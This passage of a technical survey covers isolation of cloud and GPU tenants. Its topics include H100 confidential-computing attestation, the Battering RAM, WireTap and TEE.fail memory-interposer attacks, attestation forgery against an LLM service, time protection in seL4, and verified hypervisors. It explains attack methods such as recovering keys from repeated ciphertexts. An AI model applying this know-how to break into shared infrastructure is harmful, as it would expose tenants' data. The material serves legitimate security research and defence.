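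Encryption hides the contents of the bounce buffer, but it does not hide when data passes through it or how much. An operator could presumably use the timing and volume of these transfers to estimate the length of a language model's answers. Tenants sharing a partitioned H100 made similar estimates about another tenant's model by timing memory barriers.

### How a customer checks the GPU

Encryption is little use if the customer has sent the key to an impostor. Attestation is meant to prevent this, by producing a signed report of what hardware and software is running. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how it works for the GPU:

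1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each chip and destroys all other copies. It keeps the matching public key.
2. The customer's software sends the GPU a new random number of at least 128 bits.
3. The GPU produces a report that contains this number and measurements of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key that it creates at each full reset, and uses the identity key to certify the attestation key.
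4. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the signature, the random number and the chain of certificates back to NVIDIA. It also checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

The random number stops an operator from reusing an old report made before someone tampered with the GPU. The main processor produces a similar report on the virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a customer must check both reports, and that the GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed.

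A valid attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A customer of an AI service needs to know what the approved software does with prompts, since it could save them or share a prompt cache between users. The hardware protects the software from the operator whether or not the software handles prompts carefully.

### What NVIDIA covers and excludes

NVIDIA's white paper says confidential mode protects against software attacks, "basic physical attacks", attempts to load old software, and the replay of old data. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, since an operator can always disconnect the power. The paper doesn't define "sophisticated", but one stated goal is that interposers (devices inserted into a connection to observe or change its traffic) "cannot leak data or code" from main memory or from the link to the GPU.

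In confidential mode, the GPU also stops the server's management processor, which technicians use to control the server remotely, from reaching customers' data. It disables its debugging connection and performance counters too. Before passing to a new customer, the GPU wipes its memory and blocks access until the wipe is finished. This should prevent the kind of leak in which other GPUs exposed leftover data.

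Timing attacks are harder to prevent. Gu and colleagues note that a figure in NVIDIA's white paper shows cache attacks as mitigated. Their own attack on MIG partitions relied on timing, so disabling the performance counters wouldn't stop it. They couldn't test it in confidential mode because NVIDIA hadn't released a driver that combined that mode with MIG, although NVIDIA's 2023 white paper had listed sharing a GPU between confidential virtual machines as a use for the H100.

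NVIDIA still doesn't seem to support sharing one GPU between confidential virtual machines. In June 2026, its *Supported Platforms* listed only modes that give a virtual machine whole GPUs, and all the GPUs on a host had to go to the same confidential virtual machine. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who tried to turn on both features was told that the combination "is not currently supported". In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that the newer white paper no longer mentioned several tenants on one GPU, and nobody reported getting that setup to work.

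Customers of confidential GPUs are therefore safe from leaks between MIG partitions for now, because no other customer shares their GPU, though they have to pay for the whole GPU. If NVIDIA releases the missing driver, researchers will need to repeat the timing tests, since encrypting data doesn't change how long a read takes.

### Reading encrypted memory with cheap hardware

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 used an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots.

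Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory, for less than 50 euros. It changes the signals between them so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can then use one address to reach data that the processor protects at the other. Intel and AMD had added software fixes after a similar attack in 2024, but the interposer evaded a check for duplicate addresses that runs when the server starts. The researchers extracted protected data on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and that fixing it would require changing the hardware.

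WireTap is a passive attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, who used second-hand electronics to slow down and record memory traffic on an Intel server. It targeted SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting a single program. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the machine's attestation key took less than 45 minutes.

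Battering RAM and WireTap both worked on servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, extended WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use, and to confidential virtual machines. According to the paper, earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated signal analyser.

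All three attacks depend on a weakness in the encryption, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes for Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The processor encrypts data using a key and the memory address, but nothing that changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur call such repetition "unacceptable" on the link to the GPU, which is why NVIDIA's encryption there uses a number that changes with every message.

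A simplified example shows how repeated ciphertexts expose a key. A program signs a message using the secret number 10110110, two binary digits at a time. It calculates one value for each possible pair, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and writes them to the same place in memory one after another. An attacker watching the memory sees the ciphertexts 9F, 27, C4 and 5B. The program then writes the value for each pair in the secret number to the same place, and the attacker sees C4, 5B, 27 and C4. By matching these to the first four ciphertexts, the attacker learns without decrypting anything that the pairs are 10, 11, 01 and 10, which make up the whole secret number.

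In the real attack, the number is a signature's one-time nonce, which can be used to compute the signing key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to extract Intel's attestation key. Constant-time code doesn't prevent the attack, because the values in memory still depend on the secret even though the addresses accessed do not. On an AMD server, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but the interposer read it directly from the wires.

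The equipment could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers also changed the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. A cloud operator already has physical access to the server and control of the host's operating system, but an outsider would find it hard to get both.

Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it changed the encryption with every write, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes. Intel stopped changing the encryption this way when it raised the limit to a terabyte for servers, where customers needed to protect much larger programs.

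### Forged reports and GPU workloads

The stolen key came from a server that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. Chuang and colleagues used it to sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection. Those reports passed the same checks as genuine ones, so the damage went beyond exposing the data on one machine.

Forging the processor's report also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, although the researchers broke nothing in the GPU. They took a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. The random number in a GPU's report shows that the report is new, but not that the GPU is connected to the customer's virtual machine. The customer relies on software in the virtual machine to check the connection, and on the processor's report to confirm that this software is genuine. An operator who can forge the processor's report can therefore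 substitute different software.

The researchers tested this on dstack, a set of tools from Phala Network for running ordinary containers inside Intel's confidential virtual machines. One application they attacked was a front end for a language model. Confidential computing is supposed to let users of such a service check that its operator can't read their prompts. In the attack, the service passed NVIDIA's attestation while its work ran with no hardware protection, so a dishonest operator could have read every prompt. The user would have seen valid reports from both the processor and a real NVIDIA GPU.

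Chuang and colleagues cite a 2022 post in which Phala argued that flaws in Intel's SGX chips would not affect Phala. They note that companies in this field often dismiss such attacks as laboratory work that needs expensive equipment. Their results are strong evidence against that argument, since the equipment was cheap and the attack worked on dstack itself. The results don't show that any dstack operator has carried out the attack.

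The researchers attacked Secret, a system for private contracts on a blockchain, in which every participating computer holds the same master key inside SGX. Extracting a private key from one computer let them obtain the master key, and with it the private data of the entire network.

### Who is affected by the exclusion of physical attacks

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

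These exclusions are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's promise, in its white paper, that interposers on main memory can't leak data. NVIDIA leaves the encryption of that memory to the processor makers, who don't promise to stop interposers. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's document could reasonably believe they are protected against this attack.

The exclusion matters little to a customer who trusts a large provider to guard its buildings and mainly wants protection from other tenants, hypervisor bugs and remote administrators. *TEE Anchor* makes the same point about guarded data centres. KU Leuven mentions that an attacker could still get to a server there through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance. A customer who worries about a government that can compel the provider to cooperate should therefore not rely on confidential computing alone.

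Physical access matters most when the customer doesn't know the server's operator. Many blockchain services let anyone add a computer to the network from anywhere, as long as it presents a valid attestation report, so the person with physical access to the server is the one the customer is trying to guard against.

An attacker can extract a key from a server they own and use it to forge attestation reports for other servers, without physical access to them. For example, an intruder who controls the hypervisor in a well-guarded data centre could start an unprotected virtual machine and give it a report signed with that key. A customer who checked only that Intel had certified the key would accept the report.

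Customers can defend themselves by accepting reports only from a list of processors they know are in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain services are adopting such lists, or checks that a machine belongs to a known cloud. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it runs. These measures would make the forgery above much harder, but customers must still trust someone's account of where the machines are and who can reach them, which requires less trust than relying on every administrator with access to the hypervisor.

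### A software attack on AMD's attestation

The argument about physical access doesn't apply to the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), which used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

Each of these processors contains a small security processor that manages its keys. The researchers exploited a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on it. The circuit that manages the chip's permanent secrets had weak access controls, so they could then read the seed from which AMD derives the attestation key.

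AMD derives a different key for each firmware version so that a machine with old firmware can't pass as an updated one. But someone who has the seed can calculate the key for any version, so a customer could receive a valid report that the processor has the latest security fixes when it doesn't. The result is for Milan, which dates from 2021, and doesn't show that newer AMD processors have the same flaw. A customer who gets an AMD report should therefore check which generation of processor it came from.

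NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, uses NVIDIA's own processors instead of Intel's or AMD's. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and that security managers will be able to verify this cryptographically instead of relying on contracts with cloud providers. TEE.fail works on Intel and AMD servers even though they encrypt their memory. To stop a similar attack, the new system's encryption would have to produce a different result each time the processor writes the same data.

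## Dedicated hardware and time protection

Encryption protects data on shared hardware, but tenants can still slow each other down and time the effects. A provider can avoid sharing by giving one tenant a whole machine, GPU or processor core, which is simple but wastes whatever the tenant doesn't use. Alternatively, the operating system can divide some shared parts between tenants and clear the rest whenever it switches tenants, a method called time protection. In tests, this slowed most programs by only a few percent. However, it needs a processor that lets software reset its hidden state, and researchers found that ordinary Intel and Arm processors didn't fully allow this.

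### Whole cores in the cloud

According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, Amazon's fixed-performance virtual machines keep the same processor cores for as long as they run, and no other customer uses those cores during that time. These virtual machines therefore don't share first- or second-level caches with other customers, with one old exception. Amazon also never shares memory pages between customers, which rules out Flush+Reload on merged pages.

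Neighbours may still share the last-level cache, and a Prime+Probe attack on Google Cloud Run exploited this sharing. Amazon lets guests see the processor's layout, so customers can work out which sizes of virtual machine share this cache. On a typical Intel server with two processors, a virtual machine of half the largest size has a last-level cache to itself.

Amazon's cheaper "burstable" virtual machines, meant for light work, can run alternately on the same core. AWS states that its hypervisor removes all of the previous tenant's state at each switch, but AWS doesn't list the operations that do this or describe a test of it.

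Microsoft Azure combines core scheduling with flushing. In *Preventing side-channels in the cloud*, Microsoft promises protection against "currently practical side-channel attacks" rather than against every leak. It acknowledges that researchers have found leaks between cores through cache-coherence directories, which track the cores that hold copies of each piece of data.

Both companies' accounts cover processors and memory, not GPUs. Wilson (2026) states in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that Amazon enforces confidentiality "across hardware platforms and AI accelerators by design", but the slide is about keeping Amazon's staff out of customers' data and gives no details of what neighbouring customers share.

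A tenant with its own cores still shares them with the hypervisor, which runs on them when it handles the tenant's requests. L1TF Reloaded used this sharing to read the hypervisor's memory on Amazon's cloud.

### What a whole machine still shares

Amazon's customers can pay for a host that no other customer uses at the same time. This prevents customers from attacking each other through the host's caches and memory, but it's poor value for small jobs. A customer who needs two of the 192 cores in Amazon's Graviton5 processor would use about 1% of it.

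If Rowhammer is the main worry, a hypervisor can divide just the memory chips among tenants instead of the whole machine. *Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues) describes a hypervisor that gives virtual machines separate groups of subarrays, which are blocks of rows within a memory chip, so that one tenant's hammering shouldn't flip bits in another's rows.

A dedicated host still shares network and storage systems with other customers, whose traffic can delay its own. Amazon runs the code that handles the host's network and storage traffic on separate Nitro Cards instead of the customer's processor. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a private network that links the cards and may also connect to a management controller in the server. A flaw in this equipment could affect a customer even if no one else uses the processor.

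Neighbouring machines may also share power and cooling. Researchers who study timing channels usually exclude leaks through power use and temperature, because an attacker generally has to be near the machine to measure them.

Dedicating a whole GPU to one customer has similar limits. The covert channel between GPUs on one host used the host's main memory, and another used NVLink. A provider would have to give one customer every GPU on the host to prevent both.

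Amazon promises only that one customer will use a host at a time, so someone else may have used it the day before. The provider has to erase the memory and check that the previous customer didn't alter the firmware. Amazon uses a security chip to block unauthorised firmware changes. Erasing memory and protecting firmware may not undo all damage. In the GPUThor experiments, for example, hammering used up a card's spare memory rows, which erasing the memory wouldn't restore.

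### Noninterference

The property that tenants want is noninterference, which means that nothing one tenant does changes what another can observe. Write s ≈ t if an observer can't tell two states of the machine, s and t, apart. The machine has noninterference if, for every step it can take,

s ≈ t implies step(s) ≈ step(t).

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates noninterference with two machines that each have a public and a private register. Both public registers contain 0, but one private register contains 0 and the other 1, so an observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Each machine then runs a program that sets its public register to 1 if its private register contains 1. The public registers now differ, which reveals the private values to the observer, so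 the program violates noninterference.

Now suppose the program never changes the public register but runs for 5 microseconds if the private register contains 0 and 9 microseconds if it contains 1. The program passes because an observer who sees only the public register learns nothing, but an observer with a clock learns the private value. A proof of noninterference therefore covers timing only if the observer in the proof has a clock.

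### Dividing the cache and the operating system

Ge and colleagues designed time protection to give tenants this property, including in timing, and built it into an experimental version of seL4. They tested it on an Intel Haswell processor and an older Arm processor.

They divided the larger caches by page colouring, which uses the fact that a page's physical address determines which cache sets it can occupy. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same colour. The number of colours is

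cache size / (number of ways × page size).

Haswell's second-level cache holds 256 kilobytes in eight ways, and a page is 4 kilobytes, so there are 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. In the simplest scheme, a frame's colour is the remainder when its number is divided by 8. The operating system could give tenant A the frames with colours 0 to 3 and tenant B those with colours 4 to 7. A might then get frame 1,200 (colour 0) and B frame 1,205 (colour 5). Their data goes into different sets, so neither tenant can evict the other's data. In the tests, colouring stopped the last-level cache attack on GnuPG that Liu and colleagues had demonstrated.

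The first-level cache is too small to divide by page colouring. It holds 32 kilobytes in eight ways, so each way is 4 kilobytes, the size of one page. The cache therefore has only one colour, and all pages compete for the same sets. The operating system has to flush it between tenants, along with the translation lookaside buffer and branch predictor.

Tenants can also leak information through the operating system's code and data, because each request brings different parts of them into the cache. With only the tenants' memory coloured, a sender could communicate by making one of three types of request or none. The receiver learned 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or about 395 bits per second. Ge and colleagues then gave each tenant its own copy of the seL4 kernel, stored in memory with that tenant's colours. This reduced the leak to 0.0006 bits each time, which they considered closed or negligible.

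### A switch from one tenant to another

Suppose tenant A's turn on a core has just ended and tenant B is next. The main steps are:

1. The kernel blocks A's interrupts. Otherwise, A could send B a signal by setting a timer to go off during B's turn.
2. It changes to B's copy of the kernel and allows B's interrupts.
3. It flushes the first-level caches, the translation lookaside buffer and the branch predictor.
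4. It reads the little data that both copies of the kernel still share, so that this data is in the cache whatever A did.
5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since A's turn ended, and then starts B.

The wait matters because the duration of a flush can leak information. A cache has to write changed data back to memory before discarding it, so a flush takes longer when A has changed more data. Suppose a switch takes 28 microseconds after A has changed nothing and 33 after A has changed every line. B could tell these cases apart by timing the gap between its own turns. If the kernel always waits until 58.8 microseconds have passed, which was the setting on Haswell, B sees the same gap in both cases. On the Arm processor, the gap leaked about 1.4 bits per switch without the wait and nothing detectable with it.

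### Leakage and cost

Ge and colleagues measured the average information that a receiver gained from each symbol a cooperating sender transmitted. Noise can look like a small leak, so they also shuffled their measurements 100 times to break any link with the symbols sent, and calculated how large a leak could appear by chance. These are some of the Haswell results, in thousandths of a bit:

| Shared part | Unprotected | With time protection | Possible by chance |
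|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Translation lookaside buffer | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Record of branch destinations | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

On Arm, chance could explain any remaining leak. On Haswell, the second-level cache still leaked 0.0505 bits per symbol, so sending a 128-bit key would take at least 2,535 symbols. If each symbol needs one 10-millisecond turn for the sender and one for the receiver, a well-designed code could send the key in about 51 seconds.

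Ge and colleagues suspected that the leak came from Haswell's prefetcher, which guesses what data a program will need next and fetches it early. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the 4.1 thousandths that could appear by chance.

The slowdown was small. Each switch took about 30 microseconds before padding, compared with 271 for flushing every cache. A turn typically lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds. On Haswell, padding slowed programs by about 0.7%. Most test programs lost less than 2% of their speed when they had only half the cache. A graphics program on the Arm processor lost 6.5% with half the cache and 2.5% with three-quarters. When an attacker was constantly probing the caches, that program ran faster with time protection because the attacker could no longer evict its data.

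Time protection has conditions that a cloud provider may not accept. Hyperthreads on one core must belong to the same tenant. Time protection also doesn't cover the memory bus, so stopping all covert channels would require every core to run the same tenant's code at any moment. Ge and colleagues dropped this last requirement for clouds, partly because nobody had demonstrated a practical side channel through the bus.

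### Processors that can reset themselves

Software can flush processor state only if the hardware provides a way to do it. Haswell had no instruction that emptied just the first-level caches, so the kernel had to displace their contents by reading one large buffer and jumping through another. This method was slow and relied on undocumented details of how the cache replaces its data. Ge and colleagues expected dedicated flush instructions to take well under a microsecond. Software couldn't reset some of the state in branch predictors and prefetchers.

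Amazon's burstable virtual machines depend on the same kind of reset. The tests on Haswell show why a promise to remove "all state" needs measurements to support it. Amazon's method may still work, since newer processors have more flush instructions and Amazon may use techniques it hasn't published.

Researchers have added the missing instruction to open-source RISC-V processors. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) introduced fence.t, which let the operating system choose which parts of a core to clear. Wistoff and Schneider (2022) compared three versions of the instruction in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*. The most effective version slowed programs by about 2%. It erased everything that wasn't part of the processor's specified state, so designers don't have to predict which part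 an attacker will exploit.

That processor ran instructions in order and had relatively little hidden state. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extended the method to the OpenC910, a faster, out-of-order processor, with a slowdown of 1.0%. The results suggest that large processor makers could add a reset without slowing their processors much, although server processors have more hidden state to clear.

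### Dividing a cloud processor

Flushing doesn't help when tenants run on different cores at the same time, as they usually do in a cloud. *Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs* (Volos et al., 2024) presents Marghera, a system designed for that case. Marghera relies on an "isolation contract", which describes how to divide a particular processor's cores and memory so that tenants share no part that could leak information.

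They wrote a contract for one AMD server processor, the EPYC 7543P, which is made of several smaller chips called chiplets. Some of the rules it uses to assign addresses to caches, coherence directories and memory banks were unknown, so they had to work these out first. They then built the system into Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor.

Programs slowed down by less than 2% when each tenant had its own chiplet and memory channel, and by up to 4% when tenants had separate chiplets but shared memory channels, which the system divided by colouring. Allocating whole chiplets could still waste capacity, since a small tenant may not need all of one.

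The design closed every side channel the researchers identified, but they could have missed a shared component. Microsoft says reverse-engineering is incomplete, and impractical for all the different processors in a cloud. It is working with manufacturers on contracts for future processors.

### Proofs and their hardware assumptions

Unlike testing, a machine-checked proof can cover every case within its model, but it applies to a real system only if the hardware matches its assumptions. *Formalization of security*, a 2026 survey, lists proofs of confidentiality and integrity for seL4 and for a model of KVM. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) investigated how to extend seL4's proofs to timing, and two later projects included timing in their proofs. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) addresses seL4's time protection, and *Specification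 and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* addresses a processor's circuits. Amazon's proof for its Nitro Isolation Engine is the closest to everyday cloud use.

| Proof | Assumption about the hardware | Is timing included? |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's original proofs | It works as specified | No |
| Model of KVM | It orders memory operations according to one of two models | No |
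| Buckley and colleagues | A single core without hyperthreading can reset its hidden state in a fixed time | Yes, except for shared interconnects and memory controllers |
| Hardware enclaves | The finished chip matches the circuit design | Yes, to the clock cycle |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | It works correctly | Amazon's overviews don't mention it |

The order of memory accesses affects timing, but processor makers don't specify it exactly. Buckley and colleagues therefore considered every address that a tenant might touch. If all of those addresses are in the tenant's own part of memory, the order doesn't affect anyone else.

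The researchers showed that time protection works if a system keeps tenants' addresses separate and the hardware meets a list of requirements. The result applies only to tenants who never communicate. In 2023 the researchers were still repairing seL4's own proofs to fit the modified kernel.

In the hardware enclave proof, programs must behave the same, down to the clock cycle, whether tenants share one machine or run on separate, unconnected machines. This is close to the property cloud customers want, but the proof applies to a research design built for the purpose, and a cloud provider can't inspect the circuits of a commercial processor in the same way.

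### Amazon's verified isolation component

Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and released it in 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor. The engine is a small Rust program that runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the second layer of address translation (Mulligan, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, 2025). The rest of the hypervisor decides which virtual machines to run, but must go through the engine for any operation that touches a guest's memory or registers. An attacker who took over the rest of the hypervisor should therefore be unable to read guests' data.

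Columbia University researchers had earlier built SeKVM, a version of KVM with proofs of its security. Amazon calls its own system the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. The Amazon proof, about 330,000 lines long, shows that the verified code follows its specification, never accesses memory unsafely and always clears memory before reuse. It also establishes a form of noninterference that allows some information to leave a guest, because the guest could not make requests otherwise.

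Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, and covers the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. In a 2026 talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues listed two areas of future work: the code that manages PCI devices and the code that emulates an interrupt controller. Both gaps are important because GPUs normally connect as PCI devices, and the ITScape escape from KVM exploited a bug in an emulated interrupt controller.

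Because the proof assumes correct hardware, it doesn't rule out Rowhammer or a processor flaw like L1TF. It probably doesn't cover timing either, since Amazon Science describes each request to the engine as a single step from one state to the next, without saying how long the step takes. Amazon relies on dedicated cores and flushing to limit timing leaks, and customers have to judge those measures separately from the proof.

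### Testing a GPU for noninterference

Researchers can test a shared GPU without the manufacturer's help by running the same attacking program beside two different victims and checking whether any of the program's measurements change. A difference disproves noninterference, but if they find none, measurements they didn't make could still differ. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) built a tool that tests isolation on ordinary processors more systematically. It found critical gaps in isolation on the six processors they examined, all of a type that researchers have studied publicly for years.

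A stronger test would need a contract like the one for the AMD processor, in which the GPU's maker lists every part that tenants share, explains how the GPU divides or resets each one, and states the longest time a reset can take. No GPU maker seems to publish this. NVIDIA names four parts of the memory system that MIG divides, but researchers had to discover the shared translation cache, the barriers that cross partitions and the GH200's shared counters. Outsiders know even less about AMD's partitions and Google's TPUs.

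Time protection would also need changes to work on GPUs. Flushing wouldn't stop the leak through memory barriers, because the leak comes from delays while both tenants are running and leaves no state to erase. Colouring wouldn't stop it either, since the leak occurs even though MIG already keeps the partitions' cached data apart. NVIDIA would have to prevent a barrier in one partition from delaying work in another.

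Having tenants take turns on a GPU is closer to the case Ge and colleagues studied. The GPU could flush its translation buffers and caches between turns, but it would also have to make every turn the same length, which would waste time.
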